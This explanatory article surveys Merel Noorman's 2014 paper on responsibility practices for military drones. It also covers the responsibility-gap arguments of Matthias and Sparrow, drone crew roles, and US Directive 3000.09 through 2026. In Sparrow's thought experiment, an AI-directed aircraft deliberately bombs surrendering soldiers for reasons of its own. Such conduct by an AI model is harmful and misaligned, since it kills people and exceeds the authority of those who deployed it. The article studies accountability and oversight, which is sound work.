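# Merel Noorman's "Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies" (2014)

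## What worry about military robots does the paper answer?

*Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2014) is an article by Merel Noorman, a researcher on computing and moral responsibility, about who is responsible for what military robots do. *Science and Engineering Ethics* published it online on 20 October 2013 and in print in September 2014 (volume 20, pages 809 to 826). The article responds to the concern that increasingly autonomous robots will obscure human responsibility in war. Noorman argues that continuing negotiation among the people involved determines whether, and how far, humans count as responsible for a robot's behaviour. They negotiate what the technology should do and mean, how to interpret responsibility, and whom to assign it to. The main example is the US armed forces' adoption of the unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV, or drone), an aircraft with no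 crew on board that people fly remotely or that flies partly under its own software.

Noorman wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a survey of how computers complicate praise and blame, and revised it in 2023. By 2014 she was a postdoctoral fellow at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences in Amsterdam. She often wrote with Deborah G. Johnson, a professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia. In *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, they complain that debates about such robots often treat "autonomy" as a black box. They also worked on a US National Science Foundation project, "Ethics for Developing Technologies: An Analysis of Artificial Agent Technology", which they describe in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), an article for the magazine *Technology and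 Society*. The index record for Noorman's 2014 paper lists US government support without naming the agency, and that support very probably came from this project.

### Three conditions for responsibility

On the usual view, people are morally responsible when their voluntary actions have morally significant outcomes that make praise or blame appropriate. Responsibility can concern the past, such as who was at fault for an accident, or the future, such as what someone has a duty to do or prevent. Philosophers disagree about much of the rest, but Noorman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists three conditions that most accounts share. There must be a causal connection between the person and the outcome, which usually means the person had some control over it. The person must have been able to know and consider the action's possible consequences. The person must also have been free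 to choose, since people aren't blamed for what outside forces wholly compelled them to do.

Drones complicate each of these, starting with causal contribution. Satellite links let a pilot fly the aircraft from a ground-control station halfway around the world, which Noorman uses as an example of how computing separates actions from their consequences. People who act at such a distance may not know those affected and may experience the results only partly or not at all. This can weaken their sense of responsibility and their grasp of what their actions amount to. Where software does some of the flying, its designers are also part of the cause, because they decided in advance how the system would respond, and they will rarely see the effects.

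There are also many of those designers, along with many engineers, technicians, managers, regulators and users. When many people have contributed to an outcome, it is difficult to say who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Leveson and Turner analysed the accidents and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, because each person's failing might not have been fatal without the others. Noorman adds the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, where investigators likewise found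 a mixture of design faults, human error, organizational culture and lack of training.

Noorman does not conclude from such cases that nobody was responsible. Many of the people involved could have acted differently, but it is hard to pick out afterwards which of them should answer for what happened and make amends. In their *Technology and Society* article, Johnson and Noorman likewise say that when a drone kills an innocent person, someone may still be responsible, even though tracing what went wrong can be very hard.

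Military robots can make the knowledge condition for responsibility easier or harder to meet. A remotely controlled robot can show its operators what lies over the next hill, which helps them foresee the results of a tactical decision. But the same equipment hides most of its processing from them, and people tend to trust automated systems either too much or too little. One of the Therac-25's operators had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them, and she did not notice that the machine was set to overdose a patient.

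Too much trust in an automated system contributed to a disaster in 1988, when the American missile cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser carried Aegis, a defensive system that could track and target aircraft and missiles automatically. Two other American warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains assumed that Aegis had given the Vincennes' crew information they themselves lacked, so neither ship disputed the identification. An officer on one of those ships later recalled the nickname "Robocruiser" and said that the Vincennes always seemed to have a better picture than anyone else. Drone crews depend on their instruments at least as heavily, and they have no view from a cockpit window to check them against.

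Noorman's examples for the freedom condition come mostly from civilian life. Software that issues speeding tickets or decides on student loans leaves front-line officials little discretion, and responsibility shifts towards the managers and computer experts who turned the policy into code. *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Johnson and Noorman, 2014) describes a similar military case, in which soldiers press the buttons that deploy drones. They have directions on when to press and when not to, and the devices and physical setting can help or hinder them in meeting their responsibilities. Operators still act, but they have fewer choices when software has chosen the route and orders have settled the target.

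Engineers who call a UAV autonomous usually mean that it can carry out tasks such as taking off, landing or flying between waypoints without direct human control. Moral philosophers mean something closer to free will. So if a UAV's operator loses freedom, it doesn't follow that the aircraft gains it. Much of the dispute over responsibility is about what happens as machines become more autonomous in the engineers' sense.

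### Machines that their makers cannot predict

The involvement of many people, distance and opaque screens make it harder to find who is responsible. The responsibility-gap argument goes further and concludes that in some cases a machine causes harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias named the argument and first made it in *The responsibility gap* (2004), roughly as follows.

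1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if the person had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operating manual transfers it from manufacturer to operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator then answers for the results of normal operation, and the manufacturer for any departure from the specification.
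3. A learning machine changes the rules by which it acts while it is in operation, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can, in principle, predict what it will do.
4. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility for them.
5. Society must either stop using such machines or face a responsibility gap, which traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

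Matthias explains the responsibility gap with the example of a vehicle on Mars. In the simple version, a technician steers it from Earth during a sandstorm, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, who had too little control, and society absorbs the loss as an accident. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores video images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and uses them to judge the ground ahead. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the decision that caused the fall rested partly on experience the vehicle gathered after landing.

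The argument depends most on its third premise, which Matthias supports with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every instruction line by line can inspect the whole program, and its errors are the programmer's errors. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can judge it only by testing how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, often in the place where it works. No final test is possible because the system keeps changing, and the designer has to permit errors because the system needs them to learn. Matthias calls the people who build such systems creators of "software organisms".

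Matthias argues that a system's good average performance doesn't rule out the particular error that someone now wants explained. Nearly all lifts in a building might run close to their optimum, for example, and one could still make that error. Having a human expert check the machine is often not an option, because people build many of these machines for situations where no expert is available, such as diagnosing lung cancer in remote areas, or where events move too fast for an expert to keep up.

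Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, presents the conclusion as a dilemma in which we either accept learning machines, along with harms for which no one is responsible, or reject them and lose their conveniences. Matthias thinks rejecting them is unrealistic because planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs. The paper therefore ends with a call to address the gap in moral practice and in law. It hardly discusses weapons. Missile targeting systems appear once, alongside space vehicles and electronic pets, in a list of machines that act out of their maker's sight.

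### A weapon that kills surrendering soldiers

The military version came three years later. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Neither a targeting error nor confused orders caused the bombing. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the killing would frighten onlookers, but none that could justify the act. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

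1. A war can be just only if there is someone whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
2. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it chooses to do, unless they were negligent.
3. Nor is the commanding officer who sent it into action.
4. Nor is the machine.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

The opening premise belongs to *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct during war. Sparrow thinks it expresses the least respect we owe an enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The premise also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if no one can identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war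 and that some deaths will have no culprit, but he objects to a kind of weapon that typically makes it impossible to find one.

Programmers escape blame for two reasons. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, those who deploy it anyway have accepted the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

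That seems to leave the officer, whom armed forces prefer to hold responsible. Sparrow agrees with them about existing weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the people they kill. The same rule could cover an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable, but the weapon in the example picks its own targets, and the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. Punishing the officer for the weapon's choices becomes less fair the more freely it makes them.

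To hold the machine itself responsible is to regard it as a fit object of blame and punishment, and on the accounts of punishment that Sparrow finds most plausible, punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or, if it turned out to be innocent, to remorse. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a human soldier's, so armies would gain nothing by sending it to fight in a soldier's place. Sparrow doubts that anyone will ever build such a machine.

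This leaves autonomous weapons in the same position as child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but understand too little to be fully responsible. We could still hold the officer responsible for whatever the weapon does, but that would be unjust to the officer instead of to the people killed.

It is less clear how much of this applies to drones. Sparrow says that most military robots of 2007 still needed some human supervision, that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons, and that requiring a human to approve every lethal decision would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. The Predator drones then in use over Iraq therefore fall outside the main argument. However, Sparrow expects the requirement to erode because combat is speeding up beyond human reaction times, enemies can jam or destroy the link to a human overseer, and once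 one country fields weapons that work without the link, others will have a strong incentive to follow. Even a human who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to identify which shapes on a display are hostile, and it is then uncertain how much that human is to blame for a mistake. Something similar had already happened two decades earlier on the Vincennes, which had a full crew aboard.

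Matthias and Sparrow both suppose that human responsibility shrinks as a machine's autonomy grows, until at some point nobody is responsible for what it does. They still give opposite practical advice, since Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and Sparrow thinks armies must not deploy autonomous weapons. Johnson and Noorman object in their *Technology and Society* article that accounts like Matthias's present this loss of responsibility as an inevitable outcome of complex technology. In her paper on military robots, Noorman considers whether greater machine autonomy must produce a responsibility gap, given that people decide both what the machines may do and who has to answer for them.

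## What are responsibility practices, and why might they prevent a gap?

In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, Noorman offers the concept of responsibility practices as a tool for studying how people come to be responsible for what a technology does, and how this changes as the technology develops. She begins with the community that assigns blame, whereas Matthias and Sparrow ask whether anyone had enough control over a machine to deserve blame for what it did.

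### What a responsibility practice consists of

Responsibility practices are the established ways in which a community understands, evaluates and distributes responsibility. Johnson and Noorman define them this way in a 2014 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, which cites Noorman's paper for the idea. On their account, people become responsible for something because others share expectations about how someone in their position will behave and what will follow if they don't behave that way. Laws, codes and written procedures state some of these expectations, and informal norms convey the rest.

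When an engineer starts a new job, managers and colleagues explain what the work involves. Some duties are written in training manuals, protocols and codes of ethics, and the engineer learns others while getting to know how the organization works. Colleagues assume that an engineer who accepts the job also accepts its duties. If the engineer falls short, a colleague may raise the matter privately, or the engineer may receive a poor annual evaluation. After a conspicuous failure, such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the public may demand an explanation from the profession.

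A soldier's responsibility to follow a superior's orders has a more formal basis. Military codes state it, and military courts have refined those codes, but daily routine and military culture also reinforce it. Johnson and Noorman add that, besides following orders, soldiers who deploy drones learn what they are responsible for by knowing the consequences of failure and seeing others held responsible. Other practices remain contested. When a search engine returns pornography, some people blame the person searching, while others blame the engine's designers or the website's owners.

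Responsibility practices cover forward-looking responsibility as well as blame. Noorman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts a case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, in which a programmer had to write software that would move an X-ray device up and down a pole to a height set by a technician. The programmer solved the problem as given without considering that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height, not realizing that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient to death. Gotterbarn argues that programmers have a moral duty to think about such contingencies even where the law does not require it. He argues that a "malpractice model", which treats responsibility only as a matter of whom to blame afterwards, encourages them to look for excuses. In effect, he wants the profession to change its practices so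 that colleagues expect more of a programmer than solving the assigned problem correctly.

Noorman claims that people negotiate both a technology and the responsibility for it, using "negotiate" broadly enough to include funding decisions and court rulings. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) uses Google's self-driving cars as an example of negotiation over what a technology should do. Nobody could know what such cars would be like, because their design would depend partly on what it took to convince regulators and the public that they were safe. Negotiation over who should answer for a crash also affects the design. Investigators may be unable to work out who was accountable unless designers build in a recorder that logs what the driver and the software did. Johnson and Noorman therefore want developers to discuss responsibility early, before design decisions rule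 out some ways of assigning it. They note that drones had been in development for over fifty years before discussions of responsibility gained momentum.

### Holding people to account

The best-known defence of this way of thinking is the philosopher P. F. Strawson's lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which Noorman's encyclopedia entry cites. Strawson argued that we hold people responsible through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which belong to ordinary relationships and do not depend on first proving that people have free will. We stop resenting someone when we learn that they did not know what they were doing or had no choice, and we largely withhold resentment from small children. Excuses are therefore part of the practice. This complicates any appeal to practices against Matthias, because he expects the makers and operators of learning machines to lack knowledge and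 control, and so to have these excuses.

For institutions, Johnson uses public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an employer or the public. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can question them and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Johnson infers that the nature of a technology cannot determine who is accountable for it, since that depends on what the actor and forum have come to expect of each other.

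When responsibility practices are weak, harm can occur without anyone having to answer for it, even if the technology is ordinary. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that accountability was eroding as society came to depend on computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she found four barriers to accountability. These were the problem of many hands, the acceptance of bugs as a natural part of large software systems, the habit of blaming the computer when things went wrong, and companies' claims to own their software while disclaiming responsibility for how well it worked. Nissenbaum's remedy was a "culture of accountability", in which everyone connected to an outcome has to answer for it. She contrasts this with liability. Under liability, the aim is to find someone to pay compensation, and the others may be let off once that person is found.

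None of Nissenbaum's barriers requires a machine that learns. Her analysis is good evidence that poor practices can leave nobody answering for a harm, but it doesn't show that good practices would always find someone who fairly should. Noorman, citing her own 2014 paper, draws a narrower lesson from it, that people continually change and negotiate their practices of holding one another responsible, partly in response to new technology. The changes need not be improvements. A robotics company that expects punishment for accidents may build safer robots, or it may look for ways to shift the blame.

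### The argument against inevitability

The argument below combines claims from Noorman's paper and her work with Johnson, with the source of each. It concludes that complex technology does not make a responsibility gap inevitable.

1. A robot works only within a sociotechnical system, that is, machines together with the people, rules and organizations through which they work. This is the first of Johnson and Noorman's recommendations in *Technology and Society*.
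2. Many people shape that system, including engineers, financiers, policy makers and the public, and they could shape it differently. The recommendations state this too, and Johnson defends it at length.
3. Whether humans are responsible for the robot's behaviour, and how far, is likewise the outcome of negotiation among the people involved. This is the thesis of *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*.
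4. People who release a learning machine understand in general how it works and know that they cannot fully predict it. They decide whether it is reliable and safe enough for its task. This comes from the recommendations.
5. If a machine goes into use for which no human can fairly answer, this is because people decided to trust its learning algorithm and to do without practices that assign responsibility. This conclusion also comes from the recommendations.

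Johnson and Noorman illustrate the sociotechnical system with a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver care from remote doctors. The engineers have to make sure it is adequately tested. The hospital has to train the staff who operate and maintain it, and whoever buys it has to check that it won't conflict with the hospital's other procedures. Someone who looks only at the robot and its operator will miss most of these responsibilities.

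The claim that people could shape technology differently rests on several decades of research in science and technology studies, which examines how social forces influence technical work. According to Johnson, this research has replaced the idea that each step in invention leads naturally to the next. She adds two signs that robotics was not heading only towards greater autonomy. A 2012 US Department of Defense report suggested putting less emphasis on autonomous robots and more on robots that support human decisions, and in 2011 a group of researchers wrote that making machines more independent was no longer their main problem. These examples show that several directions were open, but not that an army under pressure from a rival could easily choose among them, which is the difficulty Sparrow raises.

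Johnson also separates the decision to use a machine that nobody can understand or control from the decision to accept that nobody answers for what it does. The argument's conclusion mentions both, but people can make the first without making the second. The law already makes people answer for some things they could not control, most obviously through strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Johnson also cites other philosophers who argue that responsibility for dangerous products is part of being an engineer. However, paying compensation is different from deserving blame, and Sparrow is concerned with whom to put on trial for a war crime.

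Johnson worries partly about the effect of the debate itself. If writers treat the gap as inevitable, people may grow comfortable with machines for which nobody is responsible and stop looking for designs that would avoid them. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) makes a related complaint that fears of runaway machines distract from a more immediate danger. Filler opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's remark, in testimony on radiation safety, that delegating responsibility does not rid you of it.

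### What engineers mean by autonomy

The word "autonomous" makes the responsibility gap look more inevitable than it is. In their companion paper on autonomy in military robots, Noorman and Johnson say people tend to treat autonomy as a black box because they use the word metaphorically. They argue that the questions about responsibility change considerably once one sees how designers understand and build autonomy.

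In their recommendations in *Technology and Society*, Johnson and Noorman distinguish several ways computer scientists use the word "autonomy". Some mean a high level of automation. Others mean that a machine can navigate using an internal model of its surroundings, or merely that it responds to sensor input as its programmers intended. In 2012, a task force of the US Defense Science Board defined autonomy as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. In all of these uses, people set the task and the limits.

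Confusing these technical senses of autonomy with the moral one leads people to infer wrongly that a machine with a high degree of machine autonomy could itself be responsible, and that the people around it must be correspondingly less responsible. Johnson and Noorman give the example of drones that can take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it without a pilot's help. Engineers rightly call this autonomy, but it is very different from choosing whom to attack, and a reader who hears only that the navy has an autonomous aircraft may not notice the difference. Developers seeking money or customers have a reason to leave that difference unclear.

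The companion paper's point is strongest against imprecise claims about existing machines. It is weaker against Matthias, who describes specific programming techniques and whose argument relies on unpredictability and does not assume that the machine has free will. A system that is autonomous only in the engineers' sense can still do something that nobody foresaw.

### Two drones

Responsibility practices are easier to understand through the example of a particular machine. *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (Johnson and Noorman, 2014), an article in the US Army's journal *Military Review*, describes them as built on a distribution of tasks, so the example starts with who does what.

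Suppose a surveillance drone flies itself between waypoints. A commander decided to make the flight, planners picked the waypoints, and engineers decided long before which conditions count as normal. The software only works out how to get from one point to the next. An operator monitors the aircraft and has to step in when conditions become irregular, so she must be able to see and understand its status at all times. If ice forms on the wings and the drone crashes into a house, investigators can ask whether her screen displayed a warning and whether she ignored it. They can ask the maintenance crew about the sensors and the commander about the decision to fly in that weather. Several people may each have to answer for part of what happened, but investigators have someone to ask about each part.

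The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, operates autonomously only sometimes, yet Olsen and Andersen (2018) concluded in a master's thesis on autonomous military technology that it seems to need an extensive and stable network behind it. They also distinguish between placing responsibility on someone and that person being responsible for an accident.

Now suppose that the drone is armed and that its software learns from earlier missions which vehicles to attack. One day it destroys a farmer's truck. Nobody chose the truck, but people chose the training data, the tests the software had to pass, whether it could keep learning after those tests, where to send the drone, and whether a human had to approve each strike. Requiring approval would not settle how much the human really decides. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, describes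 agency in such arrangements as distributed between people and machines, with some practices leaving more room for people and others for machines. Monitoring is also harder, because an operator who can see that the aircraft is flying properly may not know why the software selected that truck.

Existing proposals differ on who should answer for the strike. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, look first to military commanders. Johnson and Noorman quote a stricter rule from the computer scientists Mamdani and Pitt, who say that the owner of an artificial agent takes responsibility for everything it might do on the owner's behalf, including actions the owner never approved. Under this rule, the armed force that fields the drone would answer for every strike. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls on the US Air Force to write a manual for operators who supervise autonomous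 aircraft. The manual would estimate the risk of each task as a probability, account for how much attention the operator can spare, and spell out the operator's responsibility as conditions change.

If the armed force had settled these matters before the flight, an officer might have approved the software, knowing that she would have to explain its mistakes. Otherwise, investigators might find that the software had changed since its last test, that the operator had no time to object and that the commander could not have foreseen the error. Matthias describes this gap, and on Johnson and Noorman's account the armed force is to blame for leaving it open. But naming an officer in advance would not give her more control over which truck the software attacked.

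### A modest reading and a strong one

On a modest reading, the argument against inevitability shows only that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices. Johnson says this explicitly and accepts that a gap may occur. She thinks that people in the future might hold manufacturers accountable, divide accountability among several parties, expect robots to explain themselves, or accept that no human is responsible. On this reading, responsibility practices can prevent a gap only if people create and maintain them.

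On a stronger reading, practices determine who is responsible. If a community's established practice is that the commander answers for a drone, then the commander is responsible for what it does, and there is no further fact about responsibility that could be missing. Some of what Johnson and Noorman write supports this reading. For example, they say in *Technology and Society* that who is responsible for an outcome depends on the practices in that context. Noorman's thesis in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* permits either reading, because it concerns whether humans "are and will be considered to be responsible", and a person can be considered responsible without being so.

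The texts are inconsistent about whether practices alone determine who is responsible. The *Technology and Society* article allows that people might release machines for which no human can *fairly* be said to be responsible, which presupposes a standard of fairness that practices can fail to meet. In their *Principles* paper, Johnson and Noorman say instead that people may come to *think* that no one can be responsible. Both papers start from the principle that humans are responsible for the behaviour of artificial agents. If practices alone determined responsibility, this principle would be false wherever a community had negotiated something else. The principle makes better sense as a recommendation, and Johnson supports it with a reason close to Nissenbaum's, that holding humans responsible keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe and reliable.

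Johnson makes a bolder prediction in an article summarized in Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check*. She says that, judging by experience, existing systems of liability, insurance and public criticism will ensure that humans take responsibility for their robots. She may be right, but the argument about choices can't guarantee it, because people could choose to let those systems lapse.

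The modest reading is closer to Matthias than Johnson and Noorman suggest. Matthias also says society can choose between giving up learning machines and facing a gap, and he could agree that any gap results from a human decision to use them. Sparrow's conclusion that armies should not deploy autonomous weapons would be pointless if armies had no choice. Johnson says that Matthias and Sparrow both seem to believe technology follows a logic of its own. This is unfair to Sparrow at least, who expects pressure from enemies to lead armies to remove humans from lethal decisions.

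Matthias and Johnson still disagree about how many choices people have. Matthias thinks the gap follows once people use a machine that nobody can control. Johnson thinks they can use the machine and still decide that someone will answer for it. She is right that they can make such a rule. Whether the rule would be fair to the officer it names depends on whether people can deserve blame for things they could not control, or whether agreeing to answer for a machine they know is unpredictable gives them enough of a part in what it does.

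## How did drones change who answers for what in the US armed forces?

In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, Noorman uses the US armed forces' adoption of drones to show people renegotiating their responsibility practices. Johnson and Noorman, citing her paper in their *Technology and Society* article, write that the armed forces introduced new procedures and protocols, pilots learned new skills, commanders developed new strategies, and decision-making changed significantly. People inside and outside the military then had to work out new ways to assign responsibility. By 2014 the media were prominently debating the ethics of drone warfare, which Johnson and Noorman took as a sign that the country was still developing its norms, policies and laws.

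Their list is general, but research on drone crews, Pentagon policy and the investigations of two mistaken strikes can illustrate it. These examples come from sources other than Noorman's paper.

### Who takes part in a strike

The Predator and its successor, the Reaper, have nobody on board, but keeping a patrol in the air for 24 hours takes four aircraft and 210 people. Elish (2018), in *(Dis)Placed Workers*, reports that 61 of these people work near the area of operations and 149 in the continental United States. Elish spent over fourteen months on fieldwork among people involved in Air Force drone operations, including officers, engineers and contractors.

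In a strike that supports troops on the ground, the main participants usually divide the work as follows.

| Person | Task | What they may have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Flies the aircraft from a ground-control station and fires its weapons | Whether they had clearance to fire |
| Sensor operator | Aims the cameras and the laser that guides a missile | What they reported seeing, and where they aimed |
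| Image analysts, or "screeners" | Watch the video from another base and identify people and objects | Whether their identifications were sound |
| Attack controller with the troops | Coordinates the aircraft and keeps the ground commander informed | Whether the commander received the full picture |
| Ground force commander | Decides whether to attack | Whether the evidence justified the attack |
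| Military lawyer | Advises on the target and the likely civilian deaths | The quality of the advice |

In a fighter, the person who fires can often see the target from the cockpit. Drone operations raise the problem of many hands again, this time with the people involved on different continents. An analyst in Florida may disagree with a pilot in Nevada about what is on the screen, while the commander who needs the answer is in Afghanistan.

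Drones mostly changed who could see a target, who could intervene and who knew enough to judge. They changed the law less. Elish says that the Air Force treats legal liability for a wrongful drone strike the same way as for any other weapon, and that drones did not force it to redefine what pilots are liable for. The harder legal questions have concerned contractors, because US law reserves some functions for government employees.

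During the Balkan wars of the 1990s, Predators sent live video to the Pentagon. General Wesley Clark reportedly called a commander and asked when he would deal with two Serb tanks at the end of a bridge. Military planners had expected information networks to give local units more freedom, but some strategists concluded that the networks made it tempting for senior officers to interfere. A general who watches and intervenes takes on part of a decision that formally belongs to someone of lower rank.

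Crews can no longer see how some other decisions are made. Claudia Hauer, who teaches ethics at the US Air Force Academy, says that in the war on terror drone pilots have no say in who goes on the target list. Most will never learn who their targets were or why someone judged them worth the deaths of bystanders. A pilot can answer for carrying out such a strike properly, but only the people who compiled the list can explain why it happened, and their reasons are secret.

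General Atomics, the manufacturer, also supplied no manuals with the first Predators, and crews taught one another workarounds for a ground station that often failed. In Matthias's account, such manuals transfer control of an ordinary machine, one that does not learn, to its operator. The Predator did not learn, yet General Atomics had not completed that transfer.

### Recognition and the word "unmanned"

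Elish argues that calling drones "unmanned" hides the people who operate and maintain them. The Air Force prefers "remotely piloted aircraft", which makes it clear that someone is flying. Drone pilots probably also like the name for reasons of status. Fighter pilots joked about the early Predator crews, and the Air Force did not give drone pilots their own career track until 2011, ten years after it first flew Predators remotely from the United States. Drone pilots responded by presenting their work as a skilled profession. The term "remotely piloted" supports that claim and also makes it harder to blame a bad strike on the aircraft.

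Responsibility includes credit, which people also negotiated. In February 2013 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for people who affected combat without risking their lives in it. Veterans' groups objected that it would rank above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, and critics called it the "Nintendo medal". Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, withdrew it within months. He made drone crews eligible for existing medals with a small attachment, for which the department later chose the letter R, for "remote". Colonel Eric Mathewson, who had commanded drone crews, thought that valour meant doing right for the right reasons and did not depend on physical danger. Hagel's compromise gave crews some recognition but did not reflect that view.

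Rauch and Ansari's *Drone Pilots*, which draws on diaries by Air Force drone personnel, describes work that can feel intimate even from a distance. This complicates the worry that faraway operators will feel less responsible. But few crew members have spoken publicly, as *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* points out, so it's hard to know how typical these accounts are.

### Directive 3000.09

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the clearest example of a responsibility practice that officials have written down. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed it on 21 November 2012, eleven months before Noorman's paper appeared online, and the department revised it in January 2023. The Federation of American Scientists reported when the directive came out that its stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as attacks on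 the wrong people. The directive lists human error, poor interaction between people and machines, faulty software and enemy hacking among the possible causes.

The directive sorts weapons by what the human does. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. If an operator can monitor it and stop an attack, it counts as human-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has selected, as some guided missiles do.

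The directive requires designers of all these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually or approve each attack. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the situation.

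The directive gives several groups of people something to do:

- Developers must build an interface that trained operators can readily understand. They must also design the weapon to keep within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and to stop or ask for human input if it can't.
- Testers must check it under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. If machine learning changes how it operates, they must test it again.
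- Commanders and operators need training in what the weapon can and cannot do. The Department of Defense's summary adds that anyone who authorizes, directs or operates it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.
- Three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

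The 2023 revision mostly clarified these duties. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of decisions and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

Matthias says no final test is possible for a machine that keeps learning. The directive's rule on retesting partly addresses this, since the armed forces in effect may not rely on a test that learning has made out of date. Retesting limits how far a weapon's behavior can depart from what its testers saw, though it cannot make every attack predictable. The directive does less to answer Sparrow's objection to blaming the officer, who may exercise "appropriate" judgment by sending a weapon into a particular area for a particular hour and still not choose what it attacks.

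The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also has little to do with most drone strikes so far. It excludes unarmed aircraft and munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser. When a Reaper crew picks a target and guides a missile onto it this way, the ordinary rules of engagement and the law of war matter far more.

### The policy in late 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to produce it and requires a review every year after that. There appears to be no public report of a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest one known publicly and is probably still in force. However, the Pentagon could have changed it without publicity by notifying the congressional defence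 committees within 30 days, as the law requires.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It also makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but that passage covers duties related to free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and doesn't mention mistaken strikes.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hurried revision could weaken testing and cause more friendly fire and civilian deaths. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the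 use of force". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not explain what the required judgment would look like. Putting the phrase into law would therefore make it harder for a defence secretary to drop without making its meaning clearer.

People also disagree about what the directive should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, when the important choices increasingly happen in software that combines sensor data and proposes targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made one such program, the Maven Smart System, a permanent part of its budget and planning. The South China Morning Post reports that US forces used Maven in the war with Iran to analyse data and recommend operations. Such software takes over some of the screeners' work in a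 drone strike. If the directive doesn't cover it, the duties to test it and to train people in its limits may be weaker where a human's approval depends on it most.

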